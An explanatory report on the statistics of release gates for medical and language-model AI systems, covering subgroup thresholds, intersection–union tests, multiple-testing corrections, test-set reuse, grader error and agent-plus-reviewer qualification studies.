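The two kinds of test can also disagree in the other direction. If a large employer's tool selects 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, the difference is highly significant (p = 0.005). The ratio is 0.96, with a 90% interval from 0.94 to 0.98, so the tool easily passes the equivalence test. A rule based on significance alone would penalise this employer for a two-point gap but not the small employer for a 14-point gap.

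The margin is a judgement about harm and can't be derived from statistics. A tool can meet a ratio of 0.8 and still reject many people from the less favoured group. In police work, a ratio is a poor choice when one group's error rate is close to zero. A limit on each group's false alerts, like the College of Policing's one in 1,000, is easier to justify there.

### Who should have to prove what

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on whoever alleges discrimination in a lawsuit or enforcement action. The decision has already been made, the employer may face penalties, and small differences often arise by chance. An employer with 20 applicants from one group can't produce 200 more, and presuming guilt when data are missing would condemn most small firms. Police can make a similar argument, because withholding a face recognition tool for lack of evidence leaves some offenders unidentified,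 and their victims also have a claim to protection.

The balance is different before release, because nobody is accused of anything and an inconclusive result usually leads only to another test. The developer or the police force controls how large that test is, while the people who would bear the errors can neither run it nor see the data. Placing the burden of proof on them rewards the party that collected too little data. This argument seems decisive for national systems such as the police database, whose operators can afford a proper test. It is weaker for a small employer buying software, but the vendor can pool results from its customers, and New York's rules already allow audits to use other employers' data.

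In live face recognition, a false alert rate of one in 1,000 with a watchlist of 18,000 corresponds, by NPL's scaling rule, to one in 100 with the test watchlist of 180,000. Counting each person once, only 299 Black women would need to walk past the cameras without a false alert to show with 95% confidence that their rate is below one in 100. The dataset that NPL has now used for four evaluations contains 60 Black women.

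## What it costs to require every subgroup to pass

A gate that covers many subgroups needs enough cases in each of them. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 93% in every subgroup, each subgroup has 50 diseased patients, and the gate requires every subgroup's point estimate to reach 90%. A given subgroup will score below 90% by chance about 13.5% of the time. If the subgroups are independent, the gate will block the model 52% of the time with five subgroups, 77% with ten, and about 94% with 20, even though its true sensitivity is above the threshold in all of them.

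The same gate is poor at detecting a bad subgroup. If the true sensitivity in one subgroup is 85%, that subgroup still scores at least 90% about 22% of the time. In those cases, the gate releases the model if the other 19 subgroups are far above the threshold. If the other 19 are at 93%, the gate blocks the model about 99% of the time. But it blocks the uniformly good model nearly as often, so a block is little evidence that a subgroup is bad.

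### Why lower bounds need no correction

Lower confidence bounds solve the false release problem however many subgroups there are. Suppose each subgroup must pass its own test at level α, meaning that a subgroup below the threshold passes with probability at most α. If a model is unacceptable, at least one subgroup, call it j, is below the threshold. Then

P(release) = P(every subgroup passes) ≤ P(subgroup j passes) ≤ α

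The first inequality holds because all subgroups can pass only if subgroup j passes, and subgroup j's own test guarantees the second. The proof holds for any number of subgroups, whether or not their results are independent.

Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The model is unacceptable if it fails in any one subgroup (a union), and the gate releases it only when all the tests pass (an intersection). Berger (1980) proved the result for products that must meet several standards, in a report titled *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* that appeared in *Technometrics* in 1982. The example was upholstery fabric, which had nine standards, including breaking strength, colourfastness and flammability. A realistic joint model of all nine measurements would be very difficult to build, but the proof requires only a separate test of each one, which is easy.

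Berger also showed that, under mild conditions, the chance of false release approaches α when one subgroup is just below the threshold and the others are far above it, so α is the exact limit. If several subgroups are below the threshold, the chance is usually much smaller.

Some developers might still divide α by the number of subgroups to be safe. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulates the effect on a gate that compares an updated model with the current one and allows a drop of up to two percentage points in each subgroup. In one simulation with 32 subgroups of 512 cases, the update was 2.2 points worse in one subgroup and better in the rest. Testing each subgroup at the 5% level released this update 2.6% of the time, which was already within the 5% limit. Dividing the 5% by 32 cut the rate to 0.05%, but the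 stricter tests also block more good updates.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate that blocks an update only when harm is statistically significant, the same rule as in the face recognition tests. It released the harmful update 92.7% of the time when the harmed subgroup was the only one tested, and 99.7% of the time when 32 subgroups were tested. Adding subgroups weakened the gate because correcting for more tests made harm harder to detect.

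### The price in power

Requiring every subgroup to pass gives a good model more chances to fail. If ten subgroup tests are independent and each has 80% power, a good model passes all ten only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. For 80% power overall, each test needs power of 0.8^(1/10), or about 98%.

The table applies the sample-size formula from the IDx-DR trial to a model whose true sensitivity is 95% in every subgroup, with a 90% threshold and one-sided 2.5% tests. Exact bounds need slightly more cases.

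| Independent subgroups | Chance that all pass with 240 cases each | Power needed in each for 80% overall | Cases needed in each | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 240 | 240 |
| 2 | 64% | 89% | 300 | 600 |
| 5 | 33% | 96% | 370 | 1,850 |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 420 | 4,200 |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 470 | 9,400 |

The number of cases needed per subgroup rises slowly, from 240 when the gate has one subgroup to 420 when it has ten. Most of the increase in total cases comes from having to fill ten subgroups instead of one. Dividing α by ten, which is unnecessary, would raise the 420 to about 660.

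Drug regulators face the same problem when a treatment must succeed on several outcomes. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of a migraine drug that must relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The guidance requires no correction here, but it advises careful thought before requiring success on more than two outcomes, because of the lost power. The FDA calls it "not acceptable" to make up for this loss by testing each outcome at 6% or 7% instead of 5%, as some had suggested, because that would weaken the evidence on each outcome.

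The table assumes that the model is equally good in every subgroup. In practice, the subgroup closest to the threshold affects the result most. If nine subgroups are at 97% and one is at 92%, a test with 420 cases in each passes the model only about a quarter of the time. Nearly all the blocks come from the subgroup at 92%, so removing some of the other nine would barely raise the pass rate.

Statisticians have found tests with more power and the same limit on false release, but these tests can fail a model because it did better in one subgroup. *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* (Saikali and Berger, 1998) describes one for two independent samples. A subgroup's p-value is the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed if true performance were exactly at the threshold. At the 5% level, the test passes a model when both p-values are below 5%, but also when both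 are between 5% and 10%, or both between 10% and 15%, and so on up to 50%. The limit holds because, whatever the p-value in one sample, the passing values in the other span no more than five percentage points. A model with p-values of 12% and 13% would pass, but it would fail if a better result in one subgroup lowered that subgroup's p-value to 8%. No developer or patient could accept that, so the simple rule of requiring both p-values to be below 5% is the better choice despite its lower power.

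### Overlapping subgroups

Most patients belong to several subgroups at once. A 70-year-old woman scanned on a Philips machine counts towards the results for women, for older patients and for that brand. This overlap does not affect the limit on false release, because the proof does not require subgroup results to be independent. It usually makes it easier for a good model to pass.

When subgroups share patients, their results tend to rise and fall together, which raises the power to pass all of them. With ten subgroups at 80% power each, the chance that all pass is 11% if their results are independent, about 38% if every pair shares half its patients, and 80% if all ten contain the same people.

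Overlap between subgroups also reduces the number of patients to recruit. Suppose the gate covers five features, such as sex and age over 65, and each splits the diseased patients in half. That makes ten subgroups. Each patient belongs to five of them, so 840 diseased patients are enough to put 420 in each subgroup. If nobody could belong to more than one, it would take 4,200.

Five yes-or-no features have 32 combinations, so 840 patients would put only about 26 in each. A 90% threshold at the 2.5% level requires at least 36, so no model could pass a gate that tested every combination. But a gate that covers only the ten broad subgroups can miss a failure in a combination, such as the high false positive rate for Black women in the police photograph database. A developer should therefore add a combination to the list when there is a specific reason to expect failure there.

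### When a gate does need a correction

The intersection–union proof covers only the decision to release a fixed model for everyone if every subgroup on a fixed list passes. A gate needs a correction when there is more than one way to succeed. The most common case is releasing the model only for whichever subgroups passed, which carries the same risk of a false pass as advertising the model for the subgroups that did well.

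The Bonferroni method divides α equally among the subgroups. If five subgroups share a total of 2.5%, each must pass a test at the 0.5% level, and the chance of passing at least one bad subgroup is at most 5 × 0.5% = 2.5%.

Suppose a model is tested on five brands of scanner, with 200 diseased patients per brand and a 90% threshold. Holm's method has the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and passes at least as many subgroups. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/5, the next with α/4, then α/3, α/2 and α. It stops at the first failure, and all the remaining subgroups also fail.

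| Scanner | Cases found | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.14% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Passes both |
| B | 191 | 0.35% | 0.5% | 0.625% | Passes both |
| C | 190 | 0.81% | 0.5% | 0.83% | Passes Holm only |
| D | 189 | 1.68% | 0.5% | 1.25% | Fails both |
| E | 188 | 3.20% | 0.5% | Not reached | Fails both |

Without a correction, the developer would have released the model for subgroups A, B, C and D. A gate that required all five subgroups to pass would have tested each at 2.5% and blocked the model because E failed.

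Holm's limits can rise while the chance of any mistaken pass stays at or below α. Suppose m of the subgroups are below the threshold. When Holm's method first passes one of them by mistake, all m are still among the subgroups left to test, so the limit at that step is at most α/m. The chance that any of the m has a p-value that small is at most m × α/m, which is α.

Choosing subgroups after seeing the results is worse than testing too many, and neither method can correct for it. If a developer deletes every subgroup that fails, the model always passes. Merging subgroups can have the same effect, because the average of a larger group can hide a failing subgroup, as the overall average hid the rarer scanner. A developer can prevent this only by fixing the list of subgroups and their boundaries in advance.

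### A rule that answers only where it has passed

*Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (Baghi, 2026) tests a per-group deployment rule for systems that can gather more data about a case before answering. The rule groups cases by which data the system had when it stopped gathering, such as readings from one body sensor or from three. The system answers only in groups where an exact upper bound on its error rate is at most 10%, and otherwise declines.

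A group needs at least 22 answered cases, all without error, to pass at 90% confidence on its own. If the 90% confidence must hold for eight groups together, a Bonferroni correction raises the minimum to 42 per group. Choosing each group's confidence cut-off on the same data raises it to 71. The minimum stays at 42 if the developer tests the cut-offs in an order fixed beforehand and stops at the first failure.

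The correction made the system answer fewer cases, and the size of the drop depended on how much data each group had. The share of cases answered fell from 35.0% to 30.5% on a dataset of speech and video, and from 36.2% to 1.4% on one from wearable sensors, which had far fewer cases per group. A single cut-off for all groups avoided this loss, but the error rate in the worst group on the speech and video data was then 14.5%, above the 10% limit. Errors here are disagreements with a model that had all the data, so they measure how stable the answers were, not whether they were correct.

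Baghi also tried the rule on heart recordings, using Holm's correction for multiple tests and a cardiologist's diagnosis as the standard. The system could stop after one lead, after two or after the full recording, and the three groups of cases defined by these stopping points all passed. On new patients it answered 71.2% of cases and disagreed with the cardiologist on 7.4% of those, but about a third of its answers for patients labelled as having had a heart attack were wrong. Because the groups were based on how much data the system had used rather than on disease, the patients at greatest risk were never a subgroup that had to pass, and correcting for multiple tests could not make up for that omission.

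### New versions on the same test set

A developer whose model fails will usually change it and try again. Each new version is another chance to pass, so a gate that reuses the same test cases needs a correction for the number of versions tested.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate models that were all slightly too harmful to release. Testing each at the 5% level and releasing any that passed led to a false release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. In *ProxyGuard*, Mahato and Dhungana (2026) found a similar pattern with 20 invalid candidate datasets meant to stand in for private data. Testing each separately led to at least one false approval 44.0% of the time, and Holm's correction reduced this to 1.94%. Picking the candidate with the best result and testing it again on the same data still led to a false approval 43.5% of the time, compared with 3.1%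 when the second test used fresh data.

Each candidate in *ProxyGuard* had to meet three requirements. Mahato and Dhungana used the intersection–union test, which takes the largest of the three p-values, and applied Holm's correction only across candidates. A gate with ten subgroups and 20 planned versions can likewise divide α by 20 rather than 200. In the earlier example, dividing by 20 still raises the number of cases needed in each subgroup from about 420 to about 720.

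Dividing by 20 works if the developer fixes the maximum number of attempts and learns only that a version failed. If the developer also sees the scores by subgroup, each new version can exploit quirks of the test cases, and far more than 20 versions might have been built. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats the possible versions as branches of a tree and limits the chance of approving any unacceptable version in the tree. Other methods restrict how much the developer learns from each test.

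False improvements are common outside simulations too. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) examined model updates on five collections of datasets and checked each accepted update on data set aside from the start. When any gain on the validation data was enough for acceptance, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were equal to or worse than the old model. Most of these errors involved small gains. Among gains of half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% were false, compared with at most 4% of gains above two points. The paper's gate selects each update on two-thirds of the data and tests it on the other third, rotating the thirds, and accepts it only if a lower bootstrap bound on the gain exceeds a margin. At most 1.7% of the updates it accepted were false improvements.

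Small losses can also add up over a series of approvals, which is called bio-creep. If each version may be two points less sensitive than the last, five updates can lower sensitivity by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original model prevents this drift. But *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) warns that testing every version at the same fixed level gives no overall guarantee, because the chances of error accumulate whether each version is compared with the original or with the latest approved version.

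Testing each version on fresh data is the cleanest solution, and for updates it can be cheaper than it sounds. When the old and new versions give the same answer for a patient, that patient's correct diagnosis doesn't help determine which version is more accurate. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) therefore proposes collecting correct diagnoses only where the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 5% of 10,000 new images, experts need to label 500. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) applies a related idea to trials. A new trial can reuse results from patients whom both versions flag as high-risk, so it only has to recruit patients whom the old version did not flag. Neither method saves much when an update changes many answers.

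### Fewer subgroups, more cases or a lower threshold

The simplest way to reduce the number of cases needed is to test fewer subgroups. Going from ten separate subgroups to five reduces the total from about 4,200 cases to 1,850. The developer should keep the subgroups where failure is most likely or most harmful, such as patients without chest drains. With fewer subgroups, the gate misses more failures, and a broad category such as "other ethnicity" can hide a failing group just as the overall average does.

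With oversampling, the developer keeps the list of subgroups and searches directly for extra cases from the rare ones, which takes far fewer cases than enlarging a random sample. The developer then has to weight the overall result by each subgroup's real share. In the earlier example, equal numbers of cases from the two scanners would give an unweighted sensitivity of 85%, but the true figure for a hospital with the original mix is 93%. The extra cases may also be atypical. A specialist hospital's archive may hold mostly severe disease, which is easier to detect, and the subgroup's bound would then be too high. For some rare groups, no archive has enough cases.

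Lowering the threshold for small subgroups reduces the number of patients needed even further. For 80% power, a model with a true sensitivity of 95% needs about 240 diseased patients at a threshold of 90%, but only about 42 at a threshold of 80%. However, a model that finds only 85% of cases in that subgroup could then pass, and with enough data it nearly always would. A missed diagnosis does the same harm to a patient from a small group as to anyone else. A lower threshold is justified when errors do less harm in that subgroup or when the available alternatives are worse, but not because data are scarce.

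### Partial pooling and the outlier

Partial pooling lets small subgroups borrow information from the others. A hierarchical model assumes that the true sensitivities of the subgroups are scattered around a common average, and it pulls each observed score towards that average. In the simplest version,

estimate = w × subgroup score + (1 − w) × average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where n is the number of cases in the subgroup, τ² is the variance of true performance between subgroups, and σ² is the variance of a single result. A small subgroup has a low w, so its estimate depends mostly on the others.

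Pooling often gives more accurate estimates, because many extreme scores in small subgroups are due to chance. But it is dangerous in a gate, which is meant to catch the subgroup that differs from the rest. Suppose the average sensitivity is 95%, the true sensitivities of the other subgroups have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and a rare scanner has 20 diseased patients. Then w, the weight on the scanner's own result, is only about 0.09. If the model finds 15 of the 20 (75%), the pooled estimate is 93.3%, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 90.9%, so the scanner passes a 90% threshold.

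The pooled gate would pass this scanner with as few as 13 of 20 cases detected. If the scanner's true sensitivity is 75%, that would happen about 90% of the time. A gate based on the raw point estimate would pass it about 9% of the time, and one based on the exact bound never would, because 20 cases are too few. The pooled bound is so high because the model assumes that a sensitivity of 75% is almost impossible when the other subgroups are all close to 95%. That assumption comes from the subgroups that work, which provide no evidence about a fault specific to this scanner. A hierarchical model that allows for occasional extreme subgroups would shrink the scanner's estimate toward the others less, but 20 cases can't show whether that model is right.

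Acharya and Yener (2026), in *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies*, compared pooling with a lower-bound gate on a different problem, choosing which patient groups should have priority for a health intervention such as weight reduction. Pooling mostly led to the same choices as having no gate. The lower-bound gate was stricter and sometimes selected no group. The true benefits were unknown, so the comparison does not show which choices were right, but it shows that pooling can add little caution. Developers can still use pooling to plan sample sizes and decide which subgroups need more data, while the gate itself relies on each subgroup's own cases.

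### Testing in stages

Sequential testing collects cases in stages and stops early for subgroups whose result is already clear. Each look at the data gives a subgroup another chance to pass, so its 2.5% error allowance has to be divided between the stages. No correction across subgroups is needed if all of them must pass.

Suppose a gate with ten subgroups tests each one after 245 cases and again after 490, at the 1.25% significance level each time. A subgroup with a true sensitivity of 95% passes at the first stage about 69% of the time. It needs about 320 cases on average, compared with 420 in a single test with similar power. The saving is larger where the model does better, and the developer can spend the remaining budget on borderline subgroups. The developer can also stop early if one subgroup is doing badly, since blocking a model can't cause a false release.

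The maximum rises to 490 cases, so this method helps least in rare subgroups, where cases are hardest to find. It also requires the developer to fix the stages in advance and leave the model unchanged between them, because any change would make the next stage a test of a new version.

Small test sets can make any of these procedures useless. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits and treated each digit as a subgroup, with 35 to 37 test cases per digit and an allowed drop of three percentage points. The gate blocked every update, including some that improved average accuracy. No update could have passed, because their bound works for any score between 0 and 1 and is very wide in small samples. At the 5% level, an update would have needed an observed gain of about 38 points on every digit, but the current model was already about 95% accurate.

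### Restricted release

When some subgroups pass and others have too little data, the developer can release the model only for those that passed, using a Holm or Bonferroni correction to decide which passed. For the others, the model can run in the background, with its answers hidden from clinicians, until there are enough cases for a proper test.

This works best when staff can easily tell who is covered. A hospital can switch the software off on one brand of scanner, but it can't reliably exclude patients by ethnicity if their records omit it. Even if the records include ethnicity, excluding patients on that basis may be unlawful or unacceptable. Clinicians may also use a tool outside its approved group once they have access to it.

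Background testing can be slow. If the participating hospitals see five diseased patients a month from a subgroup, reaching the minimum of 36 takes about seven months, and reaching 240 takes four years. After release, patients whom the model clears may never have the follow-up test that would reveal a miss, so monitoring has to include confirmatory tests for a sample of them.

Subgroups that have already passed need monitoring as well. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, 2024) analysed updates to AI medical devices and found, in one example, that retraining a model on data from new hospitals made it significantly worse at the original hospital. An update meant to bring in an excluded subgroup can therefore harm patients the model was already working for, so every subgroup has to pass again after the update.

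### Delay and the patients it affects

Whether delay harms the patients these gates are meant to protect depends on the care they get now. Suppose doctors currently find 70% of cases in a small subgroup. A new model would find 95% if it works as well there as elsewhere, and 60% if it doesn't. If released immediately, the model would find 25 more cases per 100 diseased patients if it works as well, and ten fewer if it doesn't. Immediate release is therefore better on average if the chance that the model works as well is above about 29%. Many developers could honestly claim a chance that high before testing the model on any patients from the subgroup.

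This is a strong argument against a 90% threshold in that setting, but only a weak one against testing. If the alternative is care that finds 70% of cases, the gate can test whether the model is better than 70%, which takes far less data. If the model misses no more than two of 22 diseased patients, the exact one-sided 97.5% lower bound on its sensitivity is above 70%. A model with a true sensitivity of 95% passes this test about 90% of the time, and one at 60% passes about 0.2% of the time. The same threshold should apply to everyone who faces the same alternative. Specificity needs its own minimum, because a model that finds more cases could also raise many false alarms.

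A few groups, such as Asian participants in the IDx-DR trial, are too small even for that. Blocking the device for that reason would have denied screening to everyone else, and excluding Asian patients would have denied it to people for whom the device probably worked. For such groups, a provisional release is reasonable if errors are unlikely to cause immediate harm and the developer must collect a stated number of cases by a stated date. Permission to use the product for that group should lapse if the developer misses the deadline, because the developer otherwise has little reason to collect the data once the product is on sale.

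## Language models and agents: gates with few cases per category

Unlike a chest X-ray model that answers one fixed question, a language model has to answer whatever people type, so the subgroups to check include types of request, languages, dialects and clinical tasks as well as groups of people. A medical assistant that handles ten clinical tasks in three languages already has 30 combinations to check. With a 90% accuracy threshold for each and one-sided 2.5% tests, a developer needs at least 36 graded answers per combination, or 1,080 in total, and that is enough only if all of them are right. If the model is right 95% of the time in every combination, the developer needs about 500 answers per combination, or 15,000 in total, for an 80% chance of passing all 30 tests.

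### Repeated answers and unreliable graders

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A model with 90% accuracy could be right nine times out of ten on every prompt, or it could always succeed on 90% of prompts and always fail on the rest. If each prompt is run five times, the first kind of model gets all five answers right on about 59% of prompts, and the second on 90%. If the prompts that always fail are mostly in one language, the second model has a failing subgroup.

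*READY or Not* keeps all the runs of a case together when it calculates a confidence bound, because repeating a prompt does not add a new case, just as a second image of the same patient does not add a new patient.

Grading is a harder problem. Few developers can pay experts to read 15,000 answers, so many use another language model as the grader. Let p be the true share of right answers, m the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

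observed score = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If a model is right 88% of the time, and the grader rejects 1% of right answers and accepts half of the wrong ones, the observed score is about 93%. On 1,000 cases, the lower confidence bound is about 91%, so the model passes a 90% gate that it should fail. More cases would make this wrong pass more likely, because the lower bound would rise toward 93%.

A confidence bound on an automatic grader's scores accounts for the uncertainty from sampling cases but not for the grader's mistakes. Experts can grade a random sample, and the gate can use their grades instead. If they find 176 right answers in 200, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound is about 84%, which is too low for the model to pass the gate. The automatic grades are still useful for finding weak categories for experts to examine in more detail.

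### An agent and its reviewers as one system

An organisation can also have people check some of an AI agent's work before using it. *READY or Not*, from the data company Scale AI, describes a gate for the agent and its reviewers together, and tests it on CliniCARE-Bench, a set of 750 questions about hospital patients' records. One type of question is whether an intensive care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, applies the clinical standard and gives a verdict of "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", along with its confidence as a percentage.

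The gate has four steps:

1. Split the cases at random into 375 for development and 375 for qualification.
2. On the development cases, choose a confidence cut-off. The system accepts verdicts at or above the cut-off and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The researchers chose the cut-off that sent the fewest cases to review while keeping estimated reliability at 81% or more, five points above the 76% threshold.
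3. Freeze the cut-off.
4. Apply it to the qualification cases and release the system only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability is at least 76%.

No reviewers took part in the experiment. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right.

Claude Sonnet 5 shows how the calculation works. The published percentages imply that the system accepted 264 of its 375 verdicts, of which 221 were right, and sent the other 111 to review. Its estimated reliability is

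(264/375) × 83.7% + (111/375) × 90% = 85.6%

The researchers calculated the lower bound by replacing 83.7% with its own exact one-sided 95% lower bound, about 79.5%. This gave a lower bound of 82.6% for the system, so it qualified. Compared with sending every case to a reviewer, the system would avoid 70% of reviews and, on these assumptions, lower reliability from 90% to about 86%.

Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified. The table shows seven of them, including the one that failed.

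| System | Accuracy alone, development cases | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Reviewer accuracy needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
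| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Cannot qualify |

GLM-5.2 would have passed a gate based on the point estimate, but it accepted so many of its own verdicts that even perfect reviewers could not have raised its lower bound to 76%. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by sending every case to a reviewer, so its 90% is the reviewers' assumed accuracy. The other 14 qualifying systems decided some cases themselves.

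None of the 16 was accurate enough to qualify alone. With 375 cases, an agent without reviewers needs to get about 80% right for its lower bound to reach 76%, and the best accuracy on the development cases was 75.7%.

Two systems with the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on the development cases, but Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so it could accept more verdicts without review. The researchers warn that the review share at a single threshold is a noisy measure. Some models use only a few confidence values, which leaves few possible cut-offs, so they may have to send many more cases to review than the threshold requires.

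The five-point margin in step 2 raised the share of cut-offs that qualified from 46% to 95% across the range of thresholds the researchers tried. The margin helps because a cut-off that only just reaches the target on the development cases has often done so partly by luck.

The margin also explains why, at a threshold of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review. It raised the target on the development cases to 90%, the same as the reviewers' assumed accuracy, and no system was that accurate on the verdicts it accepted. The result therefore depends as much on the margin and the assumed reviewer accuracy as on the agents.

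### What the bound leaves out

The lower bound covers only the verdicts that the system accepts, and the calculation treats the reviewers' assumed 90% accuracy as certain. For seven of the 14 systems, including Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the lower bound on the accepted verdicts alone was above 76%. The other seven, including GPT-5.4, qualified only because of the accuracy assumed for reviewers.

The assumption may be optimistic. Reviewers receive the cases the agent was least confident about, which are probably harder than average. *READY or Not* also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

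The researchers recommend measuring reviewers' accuracy and using its lower bound in the calculation. If a hospital checked 50 reviews and found 45 right, the observed accuracy would match the assumed 90%, but the exact lower bound would be about 80%. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-Luna and MiniMax-M3 would then also fail.

The rule also sets no minimum for any type of case. The framework allows an extra limit on severe errors, but the researchers did not apply one when deciding which systems qualified. Only 14 of the 375 qualification cases were medically ambiguous, so an agent that got all of them wrong would lose less than four percentage points of overall accuracy. An agent that answered yes or no in every ambiguous case could still qualify.

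A gate could apply the 76% threshold to each type of verdict. To pass at the one-sided 5% level, an agent working alone would have to get all 14 ambiguous cases (the smallest group) right, and at least 51 of the 59 cases with too little data.

### A guarantee for each type of request

Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, tried to give each type of request its own guarantee. The paper studies a personal assistant that saves money by reusing stored responses. A small classifier predicts what the user wants, such as the weather or a calendar entry. If the classifier is confident enough, the assistant uses the stored response for that type of request. Otherwise, the assistant passes the request to a large language model. An answer is unsafe when the classifier is confident but wrong, because the assistant then does something the user did not ask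 for.

The developer has to choose the confidence cut-off using a limited set of labelled requests, called calibration cases. Trying 100 cut-offs and keeping the best would give luck 100 chances. A method called learn-then-test avoids this without dividing the error allowance by 100:

1. Set a limit on the share of requests that get an unsafe answer, here 10%, and a tolerated chance of exceeding it, also 10%.
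2. List the possible cut-offs from strictest to loosest. A looser cut-off can only add unsafe answers.
3. At the strictest cut-off, calculate an upper confidence bound on the share of unsafe answers, using the full 10% error allowance.
4. If the bound is within the limit, move to the next cut-off and repeat.
5. Stop at the first failure and use the last cut-off that passed.

The method needs no correction because the order is fixed. The developer can end on a cut-off that is too loose only if the strictest of the too-loose cut-offs passes its test. That test passes by mistake at most 10% of the time, and a failure ends the search. Baghi's fixed-order test of confidence cut-offs relied on the same argument.

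Basu's main dataset, MASSIVE, had eight types of request and 549 calibration cases. With all types taken together, learn-then-test let the assistant use stored responses for 94.0% of test requests. Dividing the error allowance among the 100 cut-offs instead reduced that share to 73.8%.

Guarantees for separate types of request were much harder to obtain. Only the largest of the eight types, checking a calendar, received one. It had 167 calibration cases, and the assistant could use stored responses for 60.7% of these requests. The other seven had between 32 and 78 each. On a second dataset, NyayaBench v2, none of the 20 types received a guarantee, and the largest had 16 cases. Basu concludes that a developer needs roughly 120 calibration cases for each type.

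That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a fixed allowance to the observed share of unsafe answers:

upper bound = observed share + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the tolerated chance of error and n is the number of cases. With δ at 10%, the allowance alone exceeds the 10% limit until n reaches 116, even if the assistant never gives an unsafe answer. The inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1, and it is needlessly wide for answers that are simply safe or unsafe.

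The exact bound needs only 22 cases without an unsafe answer, so all seven of the smaller types in MASSIVE had enough data for a guarantee in principle. When Basu applied the exact bound to all types together with a limit of 5%, it allowed stored responses for 83.9% of requests, compared with 51.5% for Hoeffding's inequality. For the separate types, the exact bound might still have required cut-offs so strict that the assistant could rarely use a stored response. On NyayaBench v2, 16 cases were too few for either bound.

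The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the 10% limit applies to all requests, including those that the assistant passes on. The assistant answered 60.7% of calendar requests from storage, so the limit allows about one in six of those answers to be wrong. Only 0.6% of the calendar requests in the test set actually received an unsafe answer, far below the limit. But on NyayaBench v2 as a whole, the best methods answered 18.5% of requests from storage, and the guarantee would have held even if more than half of those answers had been wrong. A limit on the error rate among the answers that users receive would be a better basis for a gate.

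Basu suggests pooling information from similar types of request, or relying on the overall guarantee and monitoring each type without a formal guarantee for it. Pooling can hide the one type that fails, as the rare scanner example showed. Monitoring is reasonable for weather queries, where a mistake is only annoying. For types that move money or control devices, it is better to collect more data. This is much easier than in medicine because the assistant can send every such request to the large model until people have checked enough of them.

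### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA has not yet decided what evidence it wants for medical devices that generate text or other open-ended output. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, according to the web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

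Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes and quotes the FDA's paper in detail. The FDA would judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy would be low risk, while advising a patient how to adjust insulin would be high risk.

Before release, a developer would test the finished device, not just the language model inside it, on up to ten elements. One is subgroup performance, which covers demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy. Another is reliability across repeated runs and reworded prompts. A third penalises a device for sending too many or too few people to emergency care, which resembles a requirement on both sensitivity and specificity.

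The developer would fix the methods and acceptance criteria in advance. Graders, including any language models used as graders, would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model. Independence would prevent some conflicts of interest, but an independent grader can still accept wrong answers, so its error rates need testing too.

These are parts of a deployment gate. The most important part is the amount of evidence required, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA does not describe how much it might expect at each level of risk. The elements would also depend on the device, so they might not always include subgroup performance. And a developer could set an acceptance criterion in advance that applies only to average performance.

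For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". This comparison would be more informative if made separately for each subgroup. If clinicians also misunderstand patients who speak a certain dialect, a device that does badly with those patients may still be better than the care they get now.

After benchmarking, the device would undergo a clinical test, which could be anything from a review of old cases to a prospective study. The FDA concedes that these tests may not have the statistical power of traditional studies, and it asks how developers should set the sample size. One answer is to start from the smallest subgroup that needs its own result.

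### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

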